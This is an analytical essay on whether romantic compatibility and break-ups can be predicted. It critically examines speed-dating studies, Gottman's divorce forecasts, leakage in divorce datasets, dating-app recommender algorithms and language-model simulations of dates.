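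This is the most direct challenge to the negative results, but its sample was small. A neuroscientist quoted in *The rs-fc fMRI Law of Attraction* (Neurocritic, 2021) put it at 14 men and 30 women. Even if every man had met every woman, the 420 pairs would have included only 44 brains. Two popular people are also more likely to choose each other, so an algorithm that detects popularity can appear to detect compatibility. The institute itself described the accuracy as limited, called for further attempts to reproduce the result, and said the method was not ready for practical use.

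*Compatibility Prediction Algorithm based on Resting-State Brain Functional Data* (Kajimura, 2023), a follow-up with about 70 people, again reported that brain scans taken beforehand could predict compatibility in three-minute conversations. The predictions worked for both same-sex and opposite-sex pairs, but with different frequency bands of the brain signal. Trying several bands gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by luck. A more convincing test would fix the band and algorithm in advance, apply them to people from neither study, and predict relationship effects separately from popularity.

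Another objection is that the participants met for only four minutes. Joel and her coauthors accept that their results provide little evidence about long-term compatibility. An algorithm could fail to predict initial attraction and still introduce people who would be happy together if they gave each other a chance.

Traits may become less useful predictors over time, however. Eastwick and Joel report that general agreement about a person's desirability accounts for about 25% of the differences in initial attraction, but only about 6% among people who have known each other for weeks or months. Relationship effects become more important over the same period. As people get to know each other, a matchmaker therefore has more compatibility to predict, but popularity, which questionnaires can partly predict, matters less.

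### Many tiny effects

Compatibility could also be the sum of a very large number of trait combinations, each with a tiny influence. Joel and her coauthors raise this possibility and suggest learning from genetics, where researchers have used very large samples to find genes with small effects.

About 1,000 pairs would not be enough to reliably detect very weak effects. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09, which is 0.8% of the variance. If 300 independent combinations each had a correlation of 0.01 with relationship effects, together they would explain 3% of the variance, but a study would need about 78,000 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting any particular one. If researchers tested all 32,761 combinations in the 2005 data at the usual 5% threshold, they would expect about 1,600 false positives, so they would need a much stricter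 threshold and an even larger sample.

Eastwick and Joel conclude from several machine-learning studies, including one of 43 datasets on established couples, that all such combinations together probably account for 3% or less of the variance in attraction or satisfaction. That figure reasonably summarizes what the models have found, but the true share could be higher, because an out-of-sample test measures how much a model has learned from the available data. If the true effects are many and weak, a model trained on 1,000 pairs will learn very few of them and may do no better than guessing, even though a model trained on a million pairs would succeed.

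This objection doesn't support the claims of companies that advertise strong matches based on a few well-chosen questions. If a handful of traits had large effects on compatibility, the existing studies would probably have detected them. A small improvement over chance remains possible, and it could be worthwhile for a service that can choose among hundreds of candidates.

### Not predicted or not predictable?

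Joel said in 2017 that there was no easy fix for finding love "with the tools we currently have available". Eastwick suggested that researchers may never be able to predict attraction between two particular people. The 2017 paper compares romantic desire to an earthquake, which nobody can yet predict reliably because the process that produces it is so sensitive to small disturbances.

Baxter and colleagues give the example of a woman who finds most men unappealing but might take to an unpopular man because they discover that they both love Akira Kurosawa's films. A questionnaire that covered films could have found this shared interest before they met. The Northwestern questionnaire asked students for their three favourite television shows, but Joel and her coauthors left that question out of the analysis as too exploratory. Data on shared interests might have made compatibility more predictable.

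But the two people also have to discover the shared interest. If they spend their four minutes talking about their journey to the event, they may never learn of it. The same two people could therefore have a good date or a dull one depending on an opening remark, and nobody could predict which, even from a complete measurement of their traits.

Eastwick and his coauthors go further in their 2022 paper, proposing that compatibility comes mainly from a couple's own history, such as private jokes, a particular way of teasing each other, or support at a difficult time. This kind of compatibility doesn't exist before two people meet. Their theory would explain why relationship effects are large even though combinations of traits predict them so poorly. But they based the theory partly on those poor predictions, so the predictions can't independently confirm it. People's traits probably also affect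 what kind of history they create together, and with whom.

Larger studies could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could train the same model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs and test it each time on new people. If it steadily became better at predicting relationship effects, that would mean the earlier samples had been too small. If its accuracy stayed near zero even with richer measures, the earthquake comparison would become more convincing, although no number of failures could prove that prediction is impossible. It would be easier for a company to show that its questionnaire can predict this kind of attraction, because it would need only a correlation that stays above zero when other researchers repeat the test on new people.

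## How well can anyone forecast whether a couple will last?

Forecasting should become easier once two people are a couple, because researchers can ask both partners how they get on, watch them argue and follow them for years. A matchmaker with only two strangers' questionnaires is unlikely to do better than those researchers.

### What 43 studies of couples could predict

Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) made the largest attempt of this kind in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*. The 86 researchers pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples. The original studies followed their couples for 14 months on average, and the longest lasted four years. At the start, both partners answered questionnaires, which contained 2,413 measures across all the studies.

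The researchers sorted these measures into individual measures, such as age, neuroticism or depression, and relationship measures, which describe how someone sees the relationship, such as how often the couple fight or how committed the partner seems. For each kind, the models could use the answers of the person whose satisfaction they were predicting, the partner's answers, or both. The researchers ran random forests on each dataset, tested them on data left out of the trees, and averaged the results. They removed trust, intimacy, love and passion from the predictors because these are nearly the same thing as satisfaction.

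| Information in the model | Variance explained in a person's satisfaction at the start |
|---|---|
| The person's own traits | 19% |
| The partner's traits | 5% |
| Both partners' traits | 21% |
| The person's own view of the relationship | 45% |
| The partner's view of the relationship | 15% |
| Both partners' views | 46% |
| Everything | 44% |

Relationship measures taken at the start of the studies explained at most 18% of the variance in satisfaction at the end, and individual measures explained at most 12%. No combination of measures explained more than 5% of the change in satisfaction over that time.

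The 45% mostly describes the present. The most reliable relationship measures were how committed the partner seemed, appreciation of the partner, sexual satisfaction, how satisfied the partner seemed, and conflict. People answered these questions when they rated their own satisfaction, so both answers partly reflect one general feeling about the relationship. The 18% is a real forecast, but much of it probably reflects that happy couples tend to stay happy for another year. Change is harder to predict. If two couples both start at 6 out of 7 and one drops to 4, their initial questionnaires give almost no indication of which one it will be.

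### Why the partner's answers added nothing

Joel and colleagues use an imaginary couple, Amir and Alex, to explain why a partner's personality and opinions are of so little use in forecasting. Suppose Alex is often irritable. Her irritability makes Amir less satisfied mainly because it leads to arguments, and Amir has already reported how often they argue. Once a model includes his answer, a measure of Alex's irritability adds no new information. On this explanation, Alex's traits affect Amir's happiness through what he experiences with her.

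The relationship measures might also have left little for other predictors to explain because they resemble satisfaction so closely. To check, the researchers removed eight more of them, including appreciation, conflict and sexual satisfaction. The models became less accurate overall, but adding both partners' traits and the partner's view of the relationship still raised the variance explained by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

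The results also give some evidence that fit, meaning the particular combination of the two partners' traits, doesn't strongly affect satisfaction. If it did, the model with both partners' traits should have done much better than the model with only the person's own. It gained 2 percentage points, and some of that gain could come from partners who would be easy for anyone to live with. But most of the datasets had 100 to 400 people, so the forests could have missed many combinations with weak effects, as in the speed-dating study.

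A compatibility score can't include the most useful information in the table, because two strangers have no relationship to describe. The service has only their traits, and most of what traits explain depends on the user's own traits, which are the same for every match. Even the figures for traits may be too high. Life satisfaction was the most reliable individual measure, followed by depression, but a bad relationship can make people depressed and dissatisfied with life, so the same people might have answered differently while single. Measures of what people wanted in a partner ranked last among the 34 kinds of individual measure and contributed to the models' predictions in only about 10% of tests.

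Studies of existing couples may underestimate how much matchmaking could help, because they probably include few pairs who were obviously wrong for each other. Fit could matter more among random pairs than among existing couples.

### Predicting break-ups

Scott Stanley, a psychologist who contributed one of the 43 datasets, points out in the Institute for Family Studies' *What a Groundbreaking Study Using 43 Data Sets Reveals About Relationship Satisfaction* that the analysis used only periods when couples were still together. The analysis therefore did not test whether anyone can predict a break-up.

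Break-ups depend on more than satisfaction. *Predicting Divorce and Permanent Separation* (1985) found that people in unstable marriages were more likely to divorce if they had attractive alternatives and few barriers to leaving. Of two equally unhappy couples, one may stay together because neither partner can afford to live alone. This would be hard to predict from a questionnaire filled in before the couple met.

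For unmarried couples, the main summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Le, Dove and colleagues (2010), *Predicting nonmarital romantic relationship dissolution*. It compared predictors from the relationship, the two individuals, and their friends and family. According to Joel and colleagues, it found that relationship measures predicted break-ups strongly and individual traits less well, and an earlier review of marriages found the same for divorce. They caution that such reviews can include only what researchers chose to study and publish, and that some leading theories focus on the relationship rather than the individuals. When they tested every available measure themselves, the same ranking held for satisfaction, with relationship measures predicting it better than individual traits.

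Forecasts also depend on the time span, since a sign that a couple will part next month may be a poor predictor of break-ups over the next five years. Lantagne, Furman and Novak (2017), in *Stay or Leave*, therefore analysed break-ups within 12 months separately from those one to six years later. Some warning signs appear only as a relationship develops. Hedrih (2024), in *Researchers identify a critical threshold for relationship breakups*, describes a large study in which satisfaction tended to fall in all relationships, but more steeply in those that later ended. Researchers can detect this steeper fall only by measuring a couple several times.

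### Gottman's 94%

The best-known claims of success contradict this modest assessment. John Gottman, the American psychologist behind the newlywed study with the headline figure of 87%, spent decades observing couples in his laboratory. In *Marital processes predictive of later dissolution* (1992), he and Robert Levenson studied 73 married couples in 1983 and again in 1987. They used a theory about the balance of behaviour in a marriage to divide the couples into "regulated" and "nonregulated" groups. The nonregulated couples rated their problems as more severe and were less satisfied in both years.

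Fortune credits Gottman and his wife Julie, also a psychologist, with predicting divorce with 94% accuracy, and links the figure to research on more than 40,000 couples. But the Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* gives the figure as 93.6% and attributes it to a single study published in 1992. According to the institute, Gottman can say only that a new couple is behaving like the couples in that study who divorced.

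The main dispute is over whether this was prediction at all. The institute accepts that Gottman's first study, in 1980, looked for patterns after he knew which couples had divorced. It calls the next six "true prediction" because each began with a hypothesis about what leads to divorce. But even with a hypothesis that contempt leads to divorce, researchers need a formula to forecast whether a particular couple will divorce, with a weight for each factor and a cut-off score. If they set these after learning who divorced, they can fit the formula to the couples they studied. The journalist Laurie Abraham objected that Gottman had done this and had never tested the finished formula on new couples.

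Other marriage researchers share her concern. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* notes that studies of this kind do not predict outcomes in advance. Stanley writes on his blog, Sliding vs Deciding, that the figures of around 90% come from sorting couples whose outcomes were already known, and that the formulas will do worse on new data.

The Gottman Institute defends the newlywed results by comparing them to drawing balls from an urn with 130 white balls for the couples who stayed married and 17 red ones for those who divorced. Someone who guessed the colours blindly would have almost no chance of being 90% right, so the institute concludes that Gottman's factors must have something to do with divorce. This is a reasonable argument against pure luck if he predicted each couple's outcome in advance. Researchers who fit a formula afterwards already know which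 couples divorced. And someone who simply predicted that all 147 couples would stay married would be right about 130 of them, or 88%.

Joseph (2002) went further in *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail*, an article for the University of Washington, reporting that Gottman and Levenson could predict both which couples would divorce and when. The abstract of their paper, *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), is worded more cautiously. It calls the model "post hoc" and puts "predict" in quotation marks. The model links volatile emotions to early divorce and a flat, neutral style to late divorce. Because Gottman and Levenson built it using only the 21 couples, out of 79, who had divorced within 14 years, it can't be used to predict whether a couple will divorce.

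### Trying the formulas on new couples

Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep examined 15 divorce prediction models in *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001). To show why it matters to cross-validate a model, or test it on data that weren't used to build it, they built their own divorce formula and found that it had little predictive value when cross-validated.

Overfitting can be severe even with fewer measures than couples. Suppose researchers record 40 measures from 57 couples, none of which is truly related to divorce. By chance, the best of the 40 measures will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with divorce among those couples. A formula that combines the best five or six will appear to predict divorce even better. Among new couples, the correlations will average zero.

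Heyman and Slep also objected that 90% accuracy means much less when divorce is rare. Fewer than 2% of married couples in the United States divorce in a given year, according to the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld in PsyPost's *Psychology study reveals how divorce predictors have transformed since the 1950s*. Even a good formula will therefore predict many divorces that don't happen. In a worked example in Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions, part 2*, only 43% of the couples whom Gottman's method marked for divorce would actually divorce.

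In *Predicting Marital Happiness and Stability from Newlywed Interactions*, Gottman, Coan and colleagues (1998) studied 130 newlywed couples and identified several patterns that seemed to lead to divorce. In *Generalizability of Gottman and Colleagues' Affective Process Models of Couples' Relationship Outcomes*, Kim, Capaldi and Crosby (2007) looked for the same patterns in 85 other couples, aged about 21, and followed them for two and a half years. Three of the main patterns did not predict how these relationships turned out: men rejecting their partner's influence, men failing to calm their partner's negative feelings, and women opening a discussion harshly.

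These couples were young, came from at-risk backgrounds and in some cases were not married, so the patterns might still hold for typical newlyweds. The Gottman Institute says that a group at Iowa State University has replicated some of the divorce predictions. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* argues that enough findings recur across studies for confidence in some broad links between early and later problems. But *Does couple communication predict later relationship quality and dissolution?*, a meta-analysis of 64 studies, describes the earlier long-term results as inconsistent. It is quite possible that contempt and hostility are bad for marriages in general even though nobody can use them to identify which marriages will end.

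*When does the abuse decrease?* followed 45 violent husbands and their wives for two years and reports 90.2% accuracy in predicting which couples would part, similar to the figure for Gottman's newlyweds. Because 38% of the couples parted, predicting that every couple would stay together would have been right 62% of the time. The improvement is impressive, but it comes from six variables in a very small sample, so it needs to be tested on other couples.

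In *Predicting Marital Success With PREPARE*, Fowers and Olson (1986) studied 164 couples who completed a questionnaire called PREPARE while they were engaged and were contacted again three years later. Couples who were then happily married had scored higher than those who were unhappy, had divorced or had cancelled the wedding. The questionnaire could separate happily married couples from divorced ones with 80% to 90% accuracy. That figure excludes couples who were unhappy but still married, who are harder to classify. A counsellor can't exclude them, because nobody knows in advance which couples they will be. Engaged couples have also had time to discover how they get on, so PREPARE draws on information that a dating service doesn't have.

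### The "divorce prediction" dataset

The developers of the Divorce Predictors Scale, a Turkish questionnaire based on Gottman's ideas, later trained several machine learning models on people's answers to it. The questionnaire has 54 statements about a marriage, such as "I enjoy traveling with my husband/wife" and "I can insult my partner during our discussions". *Divorce prediction using machine learning algorithms in Ha'il region, KSA* (Moumen, Shafqat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models were 97.64% accurate, and 98.82% accurate when the developers kept only the most useful statements.

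*Predicting Marital Stability* (Frank H, 2024), a reanalysis of the data, describes the participants as 84 divorced and 86 married couples, so the divorced participants had already divorced when they gave the answers that the models use to "predict" their divorce. The best model's accuracy of 98.82% means that it correctly sorted 168 of 170 cases by whether the marriage had already ended.

The models' success is unsurprising. One statement on the scale describes the couple as more like two strangers sharing a home than a family. Divorced people will probably agree with it more often than married people, partly because they are looking back on a marriage that failed. They might have answered differently five years earlier, when they still hoped to stay together. A simple method works as well as an elaborate one on these data. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025), which also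 used the data to test a language model, reports an AUC of 1.00 for ordinary logistic regression. It also reports correlations above 0.9 among the answers, which suggests that the 54 statements measure nearly the same thing.

Moumen and colleagues gave the same scale to 148 people in Saudi Arabia online. Again, some were already divorced (32) and the rest were married (116). The best model was right for 91.66% of the test group. Calling everyone married would have been right for about 78% of the whole sample, so an artificial neural network with 80% accuracy was barely better than that. The percentages fit a test group of 60 people. If that was its size, the reported improvement from 90% to 91.66% after selecting the best statements means that the model classified one more person correctly.

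A model can pass a test on new people just by identifying those who are already divorced. *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* reported 100% accuracy from a cross-validated test, which guards against overfitting but not against this problem.

The scale might still predict divorce. To find out, researchers would have to give it to married couples, record a forecast for each and wait several years. Until someone does this, high accuracy on these datasets is no evidence that a model can forecast how long a couple will stay together, let alone how long two people who have never met would.

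### Individual risk and fit between two people

Personality helps forecast how relationships turn out. In the 43 datasets, a person's own neuroticism helped predict their satisfaction in 65% of tests, and their partner's neuroticism did so in 33%. In another study, *Machine learning meets partner matching*, personality explained 37% of the variance in relationship quality four years later, in a cross-validated test. This is the best result for personality among the studies discussed here, and about three times the 12% that individual measures explained at the end of the 43 studies.

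Part of the difference may come from who was in the sample. The 37% figure includes people who had separated by the time they rated the relationship and who, according to the paper, may judge it more harshly in hindsight. If a fifth of the participants had separated and rated their former relationship three points lower on average than the others did, with a standard deviation of one point within each group, separation alone would account for 59% of the variance in ratings. A model that was moderately good at predicting separation could therefore explain a large share of the variance in "relationship quality" without being able to tell which of the couples still together were happiest.

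The 37% covers everything the models learned from personality, including traits that would make someone unhappy with almost any partner, and the participants had already found their partners. The result therefore supports forecasting the risk of separation for existing couples more than choosing between strangers. Using personality to predict separation four years ahead would still be valuable.

For such risks to justify matching, some pairings would have to add risk beyond what each partner brings. *Mental distress predicts divorce over 16 years* describes two earlier studies of mental health that reached different conclusions about this. In a small group of patients, couples with one depressed partner divorced no more often than the general population, but couples with two depressed partners divorced eight times as often, which would be an effect of the combination. A later study by Butterworth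 and Rodgers followed 3,230 couples from the general population for three years. Mental health problems in either partner made separation more likely, but when both partners had problems, the risk was no higher than their individual risks would suggest.

The difference matters a great deal to a matchmaker. A hypothetical service with 200 people who have mental health problems and 200 who do not could pair people with others like themselves, making 100 couples of each kind, or it could make 200 mixed couples. The table uses invented risks, starting from a 5% chance of separation when neither partner has problems.

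| How the risks combine | Risk with one affected partner | Risk with two affected partners | Separations if like is paired with like | Separations if all couples are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner's problems add 5 points | 10% | 15% | 20 | 20 |
| Each partner's problems double the risk | 10% | 20% | 25 | 20 |
| Only the combination is harmful | 5% | 40% | 45 | 10 |

If the combination causes the harm, as in the small study, good matching could prevent most of the separations. If the risks add up, matching prevents none. In the intermediate case, mixed couples separate slightly less often overall, but only because the people without problems take on more risk. The larger study fits the first two rows much better than the third.

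*Relationship dissatisfaction and other risk factors for future relationship dissolution* tested, in 18,523 couples, whether dissatisfaction raised the risk of a breakup more when couples also had other risk factors. It found no significant sign of this, but according to the paper, even a sample of this size can miss some combined effects.

A dating service could still use individual risks to screen its customers, as eHarmony did. In the first row of the table, refusing everyone with mental health problems would cut the separation rate among the service's own couples from 10% to 5%. The people it refused would presumably look for partners elsewhere, and their risk of separation would not change.

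## Do behavioural data and language models do better?

Most of the studies that found so little compatibility to predict relied on questionnaires, and some covered only a few hundred people. Dating apps record which profiles users like and skip, so they don't depend on users knowing what they want, and they collect far more data than a university could. *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization* (Rios, Saban and Zheng, 2022) describes an American app whose roughly 800,000 active users typically see three profiles a day. If they all logged in, they would make more than two million decisions in a day. With that much data, a model might find the many weak effects that a study of 1,000 pairs would miss.

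Language models could imitate two people and simulate a conversation between them before they meet. If compatibility comes from how two people talk to each other, this could detect it, while comparing their questionnaire answers will miss it. A language model can also use details that no questionnaire covers, such as a love of Kurosawa's films.

### Recommending people who can say no

Apps that learn from behaviour use reciprocal recommendation, which recommends people to each other based on what both are likely to want. According to *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026), the conventional method ranks candidates by the chance of a mutual like, calculated by multiplying each person's chance of liking the other.

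This method ignores competition. Suppose Nina has a 60% chance of liking Omar and a 40% chance of liking Paul, and each man has a 50% chance of liking her back if he looks at her profile. Omar is popular, so Nina would be fifth in his list of admirers, but she would be first in Paul's. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, describes a common assumption that users always look at the first profile in a list, have a 1/2 chance of looking at the second, a 1/3 chance of looking at the third, and so on.

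| Nina's list | Chance of a match with Omar | Chance of a match with Paul | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, then Paul | 1 × 0.6 × 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 1/2 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Paul, then Omar | 1/2 × 0.6 × 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.03 | 1 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.23 |

The conventional method would put Omar first, because 0.6 × 0.5 is more than 0.4 × 0.5. Putting Paul first raises the expected number of matches by 44%, even though the system has no new information about who suits whom.

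A platform that tries too hard to keep the queues short might show some users people they like less, so that others have a better chance. Tomita's method instead looks for a set of lists in which each user's list is the best one for that user, given everyone else's. This resembles a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In experiments with artificial data and data from a large dating platform, the method achieved a higher expected number of matches than earlier methods. However, that number is calculated from estimates of who will like whom, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

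### From likes to conversations

Rios and colleagues tested a reciprocal algorithm, which estimated how likely each user was to like a profile and how likely the other person was to like the user back. It also accounted for how often people logged in and how many matches they had recently had, because each additional match made a user at least 3% less likely to like a new profile. In two field experiments, they compared a local market that used the new algorithm with others that kept the old one. The new algorithm produced at least 27% more matches.

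This is good evidence that reciprocal recommendation can increase mutual likes. It is weaker evidence about compatibility, because a system can also get more matches by predicting who is popular, who likes many profiles and who will log in. In simulations, about 80% of the improvement came from better estimates of whether each user would like the other, but those estimates can reflect popularity as well as individual taste.

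More matches also may not lead to more dates. Suppose 10 out of 100 matches lead to a date. If matches rise to 127 but users have less time for each, and only 8% lead to a date, there will still be about 10 dates. This is plausible because users in the study became less interested in new profiles as their matches increased. CoupLink's field experiment in Japan also measured outcomes only as far as mutual likes.

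Tinder measures conversations, which it calls "sparks". DatingNews' *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations* (2026) quotes Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, calling sparks "the only objective" of its machine-learning algorithms. Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) reports that 4% increase for December 2025. The algorithm may not have caused it, because other features of the app, or its users, could have changed during the year. An algorithm designed to increase conversations may also favour people who reply to everyone, and two people can exchange many messages without meeting.

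### The Columbia speed dates

Several researchers have tested language models on real dates using a public dataset from Columbia University. Fisman and Iyengar (2004) collected the data at speed-dating events between 2002 and 2004. Each participant had a four-minute date with everyone of the opposite sex, then said whether they wanted to see the person again. They also rated each partner on attractiveness, sincerity, intelligence, fun, ambition and shared interests.

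According to OpenML, which hosts the data, 1,380 of the 8,378 rows (16.5%) are matches, meaning both people said yes. Each date takes up two rows, one for each person, so there were about 4,190 dates and 690 matches. A program that always answered "no match" would be right 83.5% of the time.

Individual decisions are more evenly divided. *Using machine learning to predict romantic compatibility*, a blog analysis of the larger events, found that men said yes to 48.5% of their dates and women to 33.5%. If the two people's decisions were independent, about 16% of dates would end in a match, and 15.5% did. Participants were therefore no more likely to say yes to someone who said yes to them than to anyone else, although desirable people tend to be choosier, which could hide some mutual attraction.

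The same analysis tested a model that had no information about who suits whom. Using mainly each person's choosiness (how often they said yes to others) and popularity (how often others said yes to them and the average ratings they received), the model correctly predicted about 75% of men's decisions and 76% of women's. It was right about matches 85.7% of the time, barely better than the 84.5% for always answering "no match" at these events, and it found only 17% of the matches. A matchmaker couldn't use this model before an event, because it relies on ratings from the dates.

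### Simulated dates in *Love First, Know Later*

In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang and colleagues test whether a simulated date predicts a real one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first turns each participant's age, interests, self-ratings and preferences into a 300- to 500-word character description. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, then plays both characters. On each turn, it writes one character's private thoughts and spoken words, and the other character receives only the spoken words.

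Afterwards, another language model, the "love observer", receives both descriptions and the transcript. The researchers prompt it to act as a relationship psychologist and rate the couple's compatibility from 0 to 10, considering shared interests and values, conversation quality, signs of attraction and long-term potential. They can also give it ten real examples, five matches and five non-matches, to help it adjust its ratings.

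The table shows the results when the methods had only information from before the date. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number.

| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Love observer | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Observer's rating combined with the two characters' own ratings | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Similarity | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The observer's AUC of 0.60 is only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. By AUC, the language-model methods exceed only the similarity baseline, although Shang and colleagues write that these methods exceed the baselines. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that involves no simulation, did as well as the observer and better than the combined ratings.

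The observer's lead of 0.01 in F1 is not convincing either. An F1 of 0.67 would be very surprising alongside an AUC of 0.60 if only 16.5% of the test cases were matches. The researchers may have tested the methods on roughly equal numbers of matches and non-matches. In that case, calling every pair a match would also give an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. In the paper's other test, on questionnaire data from people who were married or already divorced, the observer had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 1.00 for logistic regression.

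The observer might also have made better predictions with a different prompt. It was prompted to apply the theory that similar people attract each other, which has little support from studies of real dates.

Shang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect improvement. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the prediction error is no larger than

L₁ε + L₂δ

Here ε is the difference between how the simulated people behave and how the real people would behave, δ measures how unpredictable people are at the critical moments that decide a relationship, and L₁ and L₂ are constants. A better language model could reduce ε but not δ, which is a property of the people themselves. The paper assumes that δ is small, so the proof doesn't show whether compatibility is predictable. If a chance remark can make a date go well or badly, even a perfect simulation of both people will sometimes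 predict the wrong outcome.

### What CogniPair's 77.8% means

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CogniPair*, used GPT-4o to build a more elaborate simulation, with a "digital twin" of each of 551 participants in the Columbia events. Each twin has separate modules for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals, which compete to influence what it says next. This design is based on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. After an eight-turn conversation, the twins rate each other and decide whether to meet again. The paper reports 77.8% accuracy in predicting matches.

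Accuracy is the share of cases in which the simulation and the real participants reached the same result. CogniPair defines a match as both twins accepting. If the 77.8% is based on this definition, it is almost six percentage points below the 83.5% that a program would score by always answering "no match". CogniPair might still find some real matches, which that program never would, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many.

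The paper also uses "match decisions" to mean one person's yes or no. About 41% of those decisions were yes at the larger events, so always answering no would be right about 59% of the time. On this reading, 77.8% is substantially better than guessing, but only slightly better than the blog model that used popularity and choosiness.

A further table in the paper shows where the accuracy comes from.

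| Preferences in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time 1 only | 58.9% |
| Times 1 and 2 | 69.4% |
| All time points | 77.8% |

With only the first set of preferences, the twins did no better than always answering no to individual decisions, and far worse than always answering "no match". According to the blog post *speed dating part1*, the Columbia study surveyed participants before and right after the event (Time 1), the day after (Time 2), and three to four weeks later (Time 3). If CogniPair took the later preferences from the participants' own answers, its best result depends on information leaked from after the event. If the twins developed those preferences by themselves during the simulation, there is no leakage, and a matchmaker could use the same method before a date.

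Ye and colleagues also asked 20 people to watch their own twins on simulated dates. The participants rated the twins' behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for accuracy and agreed with 74% of their choices. This suggests that people recognised themselves in the twins, but because the dates were simulated, it doesn't show that they would have liked the same people after meeting them.

### Cognibit's regression baseline

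*Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, compares CogniPair with several simpler methods on the Columbia data. Cognibit's own method in this comparison is a formula that weights different kinds of information and doesn't use a language model.

| Method | Uses information from after the date | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogniPair | Depends on the source of the later preferences | 77.8% | Not given |
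| Logistic regression | Yes | 75.3% | 0.840 |
| Cognibit's full formula | Yes | 71.5% | 0.799 |
| Cognibit's pre-date formula | No | 65.7% | 0.764 |
| Similarity | Not stated | 42.0% | 0.623 |

The regression uses ratings that participants gave each other after their dates. This is information leakage, so its results don't show that a simple method can nearly equal CogniPair. Ye and colleagues explain the leakage, and argue that CogniPair had the harder task because it worked from profiles made before the dates. That argument holds only if CogniPair's later preferences did not come from the participants.

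A matchmaker therefore can't use the regression to judge how well a simple method would do before a date, so the pre-date formula is a more relevant comparison. Its 65.7% accuracy is probably for predicting one person's decision rather than a match, because the weakest methods' accuracy and F1 scores are about what a program would get by nearly always answering yes if 42% of the correct answers were yes. Always answering no would then be right about 58% of the time, so the formula does better than guessing.

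An AUC of 0.764 is also much higher than the 0.61 that Shang and colleagues got from logistic regression with pre-date information. The two studies probably predicted different outcomes, and one person's decision is easier to predict from their general choosiness and the other person's popularity. If the 80% of the data used for training and the 20% used for testing included different dates of the same people, that would also raise the AUC. The higher figure therefore isn't evidence that the formula detects compatibility. Consistent with the earlier research, the formula became 3 percentage points more accurate when Ye and colleagues removed similarity of personality.

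Cognibit also tested a complete matchmaking system that reduces 200 candidates to five. A formula picks the best 20, their twins have short simulated conversations with the user's twin, and the system combines the results. An independent language model rated the final matches 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.82 when the system used only the formula and 2.21 for random candidates. The candidates were written personas, so nobody could check the ratings against a real date, and the improvement shows that one language model agreed with another about which pairs looked compatible.

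*NBQ* (2026) takes a similar approach to interviews, presenting a system that chooses the next question to ask a user. The researchers tested its matchmaking on 50 pairs that they had defined as true matches, and tested the search for high-scoring partners on 100,000 artificial users. Such tests can show whether a system finds the intended pairs, but not whether those people would like each other.

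### When AI matchmakers introduce real people

Cognibit describes a 14-day pilot of an AI matchmaker with 20 people from one city. Their digital twins talked to other users' twins, while a location-based game encouraged the users to go out and meet. Eight participants had a total of 18 in-person meetings, six of which went badly. Four of the 20 never engaged with the system.

The pilot measured an outcome that most apps can't observe, but it had no control group. Participants received $200, three quarters of them came from anxiety support groups, and the game, rather than the twins, may have caused some of the meetings. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that people given random profiles might have met just as often, and they propose a randomised comparison as the most important next step. They didn't track whether any relationships lasted beyond the study.

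*“이 사람은 어때?”…AI가 이어준 소개팅, 진짜 커플 됐다* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a 33-year-old woman in the United States who talked to the AI matchmaker Amata for several weeks. In November 2025 it introduced her to a man who had also grown up in several countries, wanted a serious relationship and did not plan to have children. They were still together in August 2026. This one success doesn't show how often Amata's introductions lead to relationships, or how often other introductions between people with the same plans would.

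The article also reports complaints that AI matchmakers exaggerate people's qualities, describe different people in similar terms, and merely repeat the preferences users gave them. Celeste Amadon, the founder of Known, says its AI has to rely on how people describe themselves in interviews. A conversation with a language model can collect more detail than a questionnaire, but it is still self-description.

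### Does the information exist before the date?

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Mistral-Nemo are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results don't show the limit of what language models can do. A stronger model might imitate people more faithfully, detect contradictions in what they say, or generate better questions. How much this would help depends on whether the information needed for prediction exists before two people meet.

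A simulated conversation can't reveal facts about the participants that aren't in their profiles. Beyond those, the model can only draw on its general knowledge of people, which may be useful, or invent details. CogniPair gives an example with two users, Emma and Michael. Emma's profile mentions travel and Michael's mentions cooking, but neither mentions Japan. In the simulation, Emma's twin says that Japan was the most fascinating country she has visited, Michael's twin says it is at the top of his list, and both decide they want to meet. A real Emma might never have been to Japan. In another run, the twins might talk about something else and get on less well.

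A better interview could solve part of this problem by asking Emma where she has travelled. Behavioural data could also help, for example by showing that she often likes people who mention food. In both cases the information exists before the date, but the profile doesn't contain it. But no interview can record what Michael will say when the waiter spills a drink on him, or how Emma will react.

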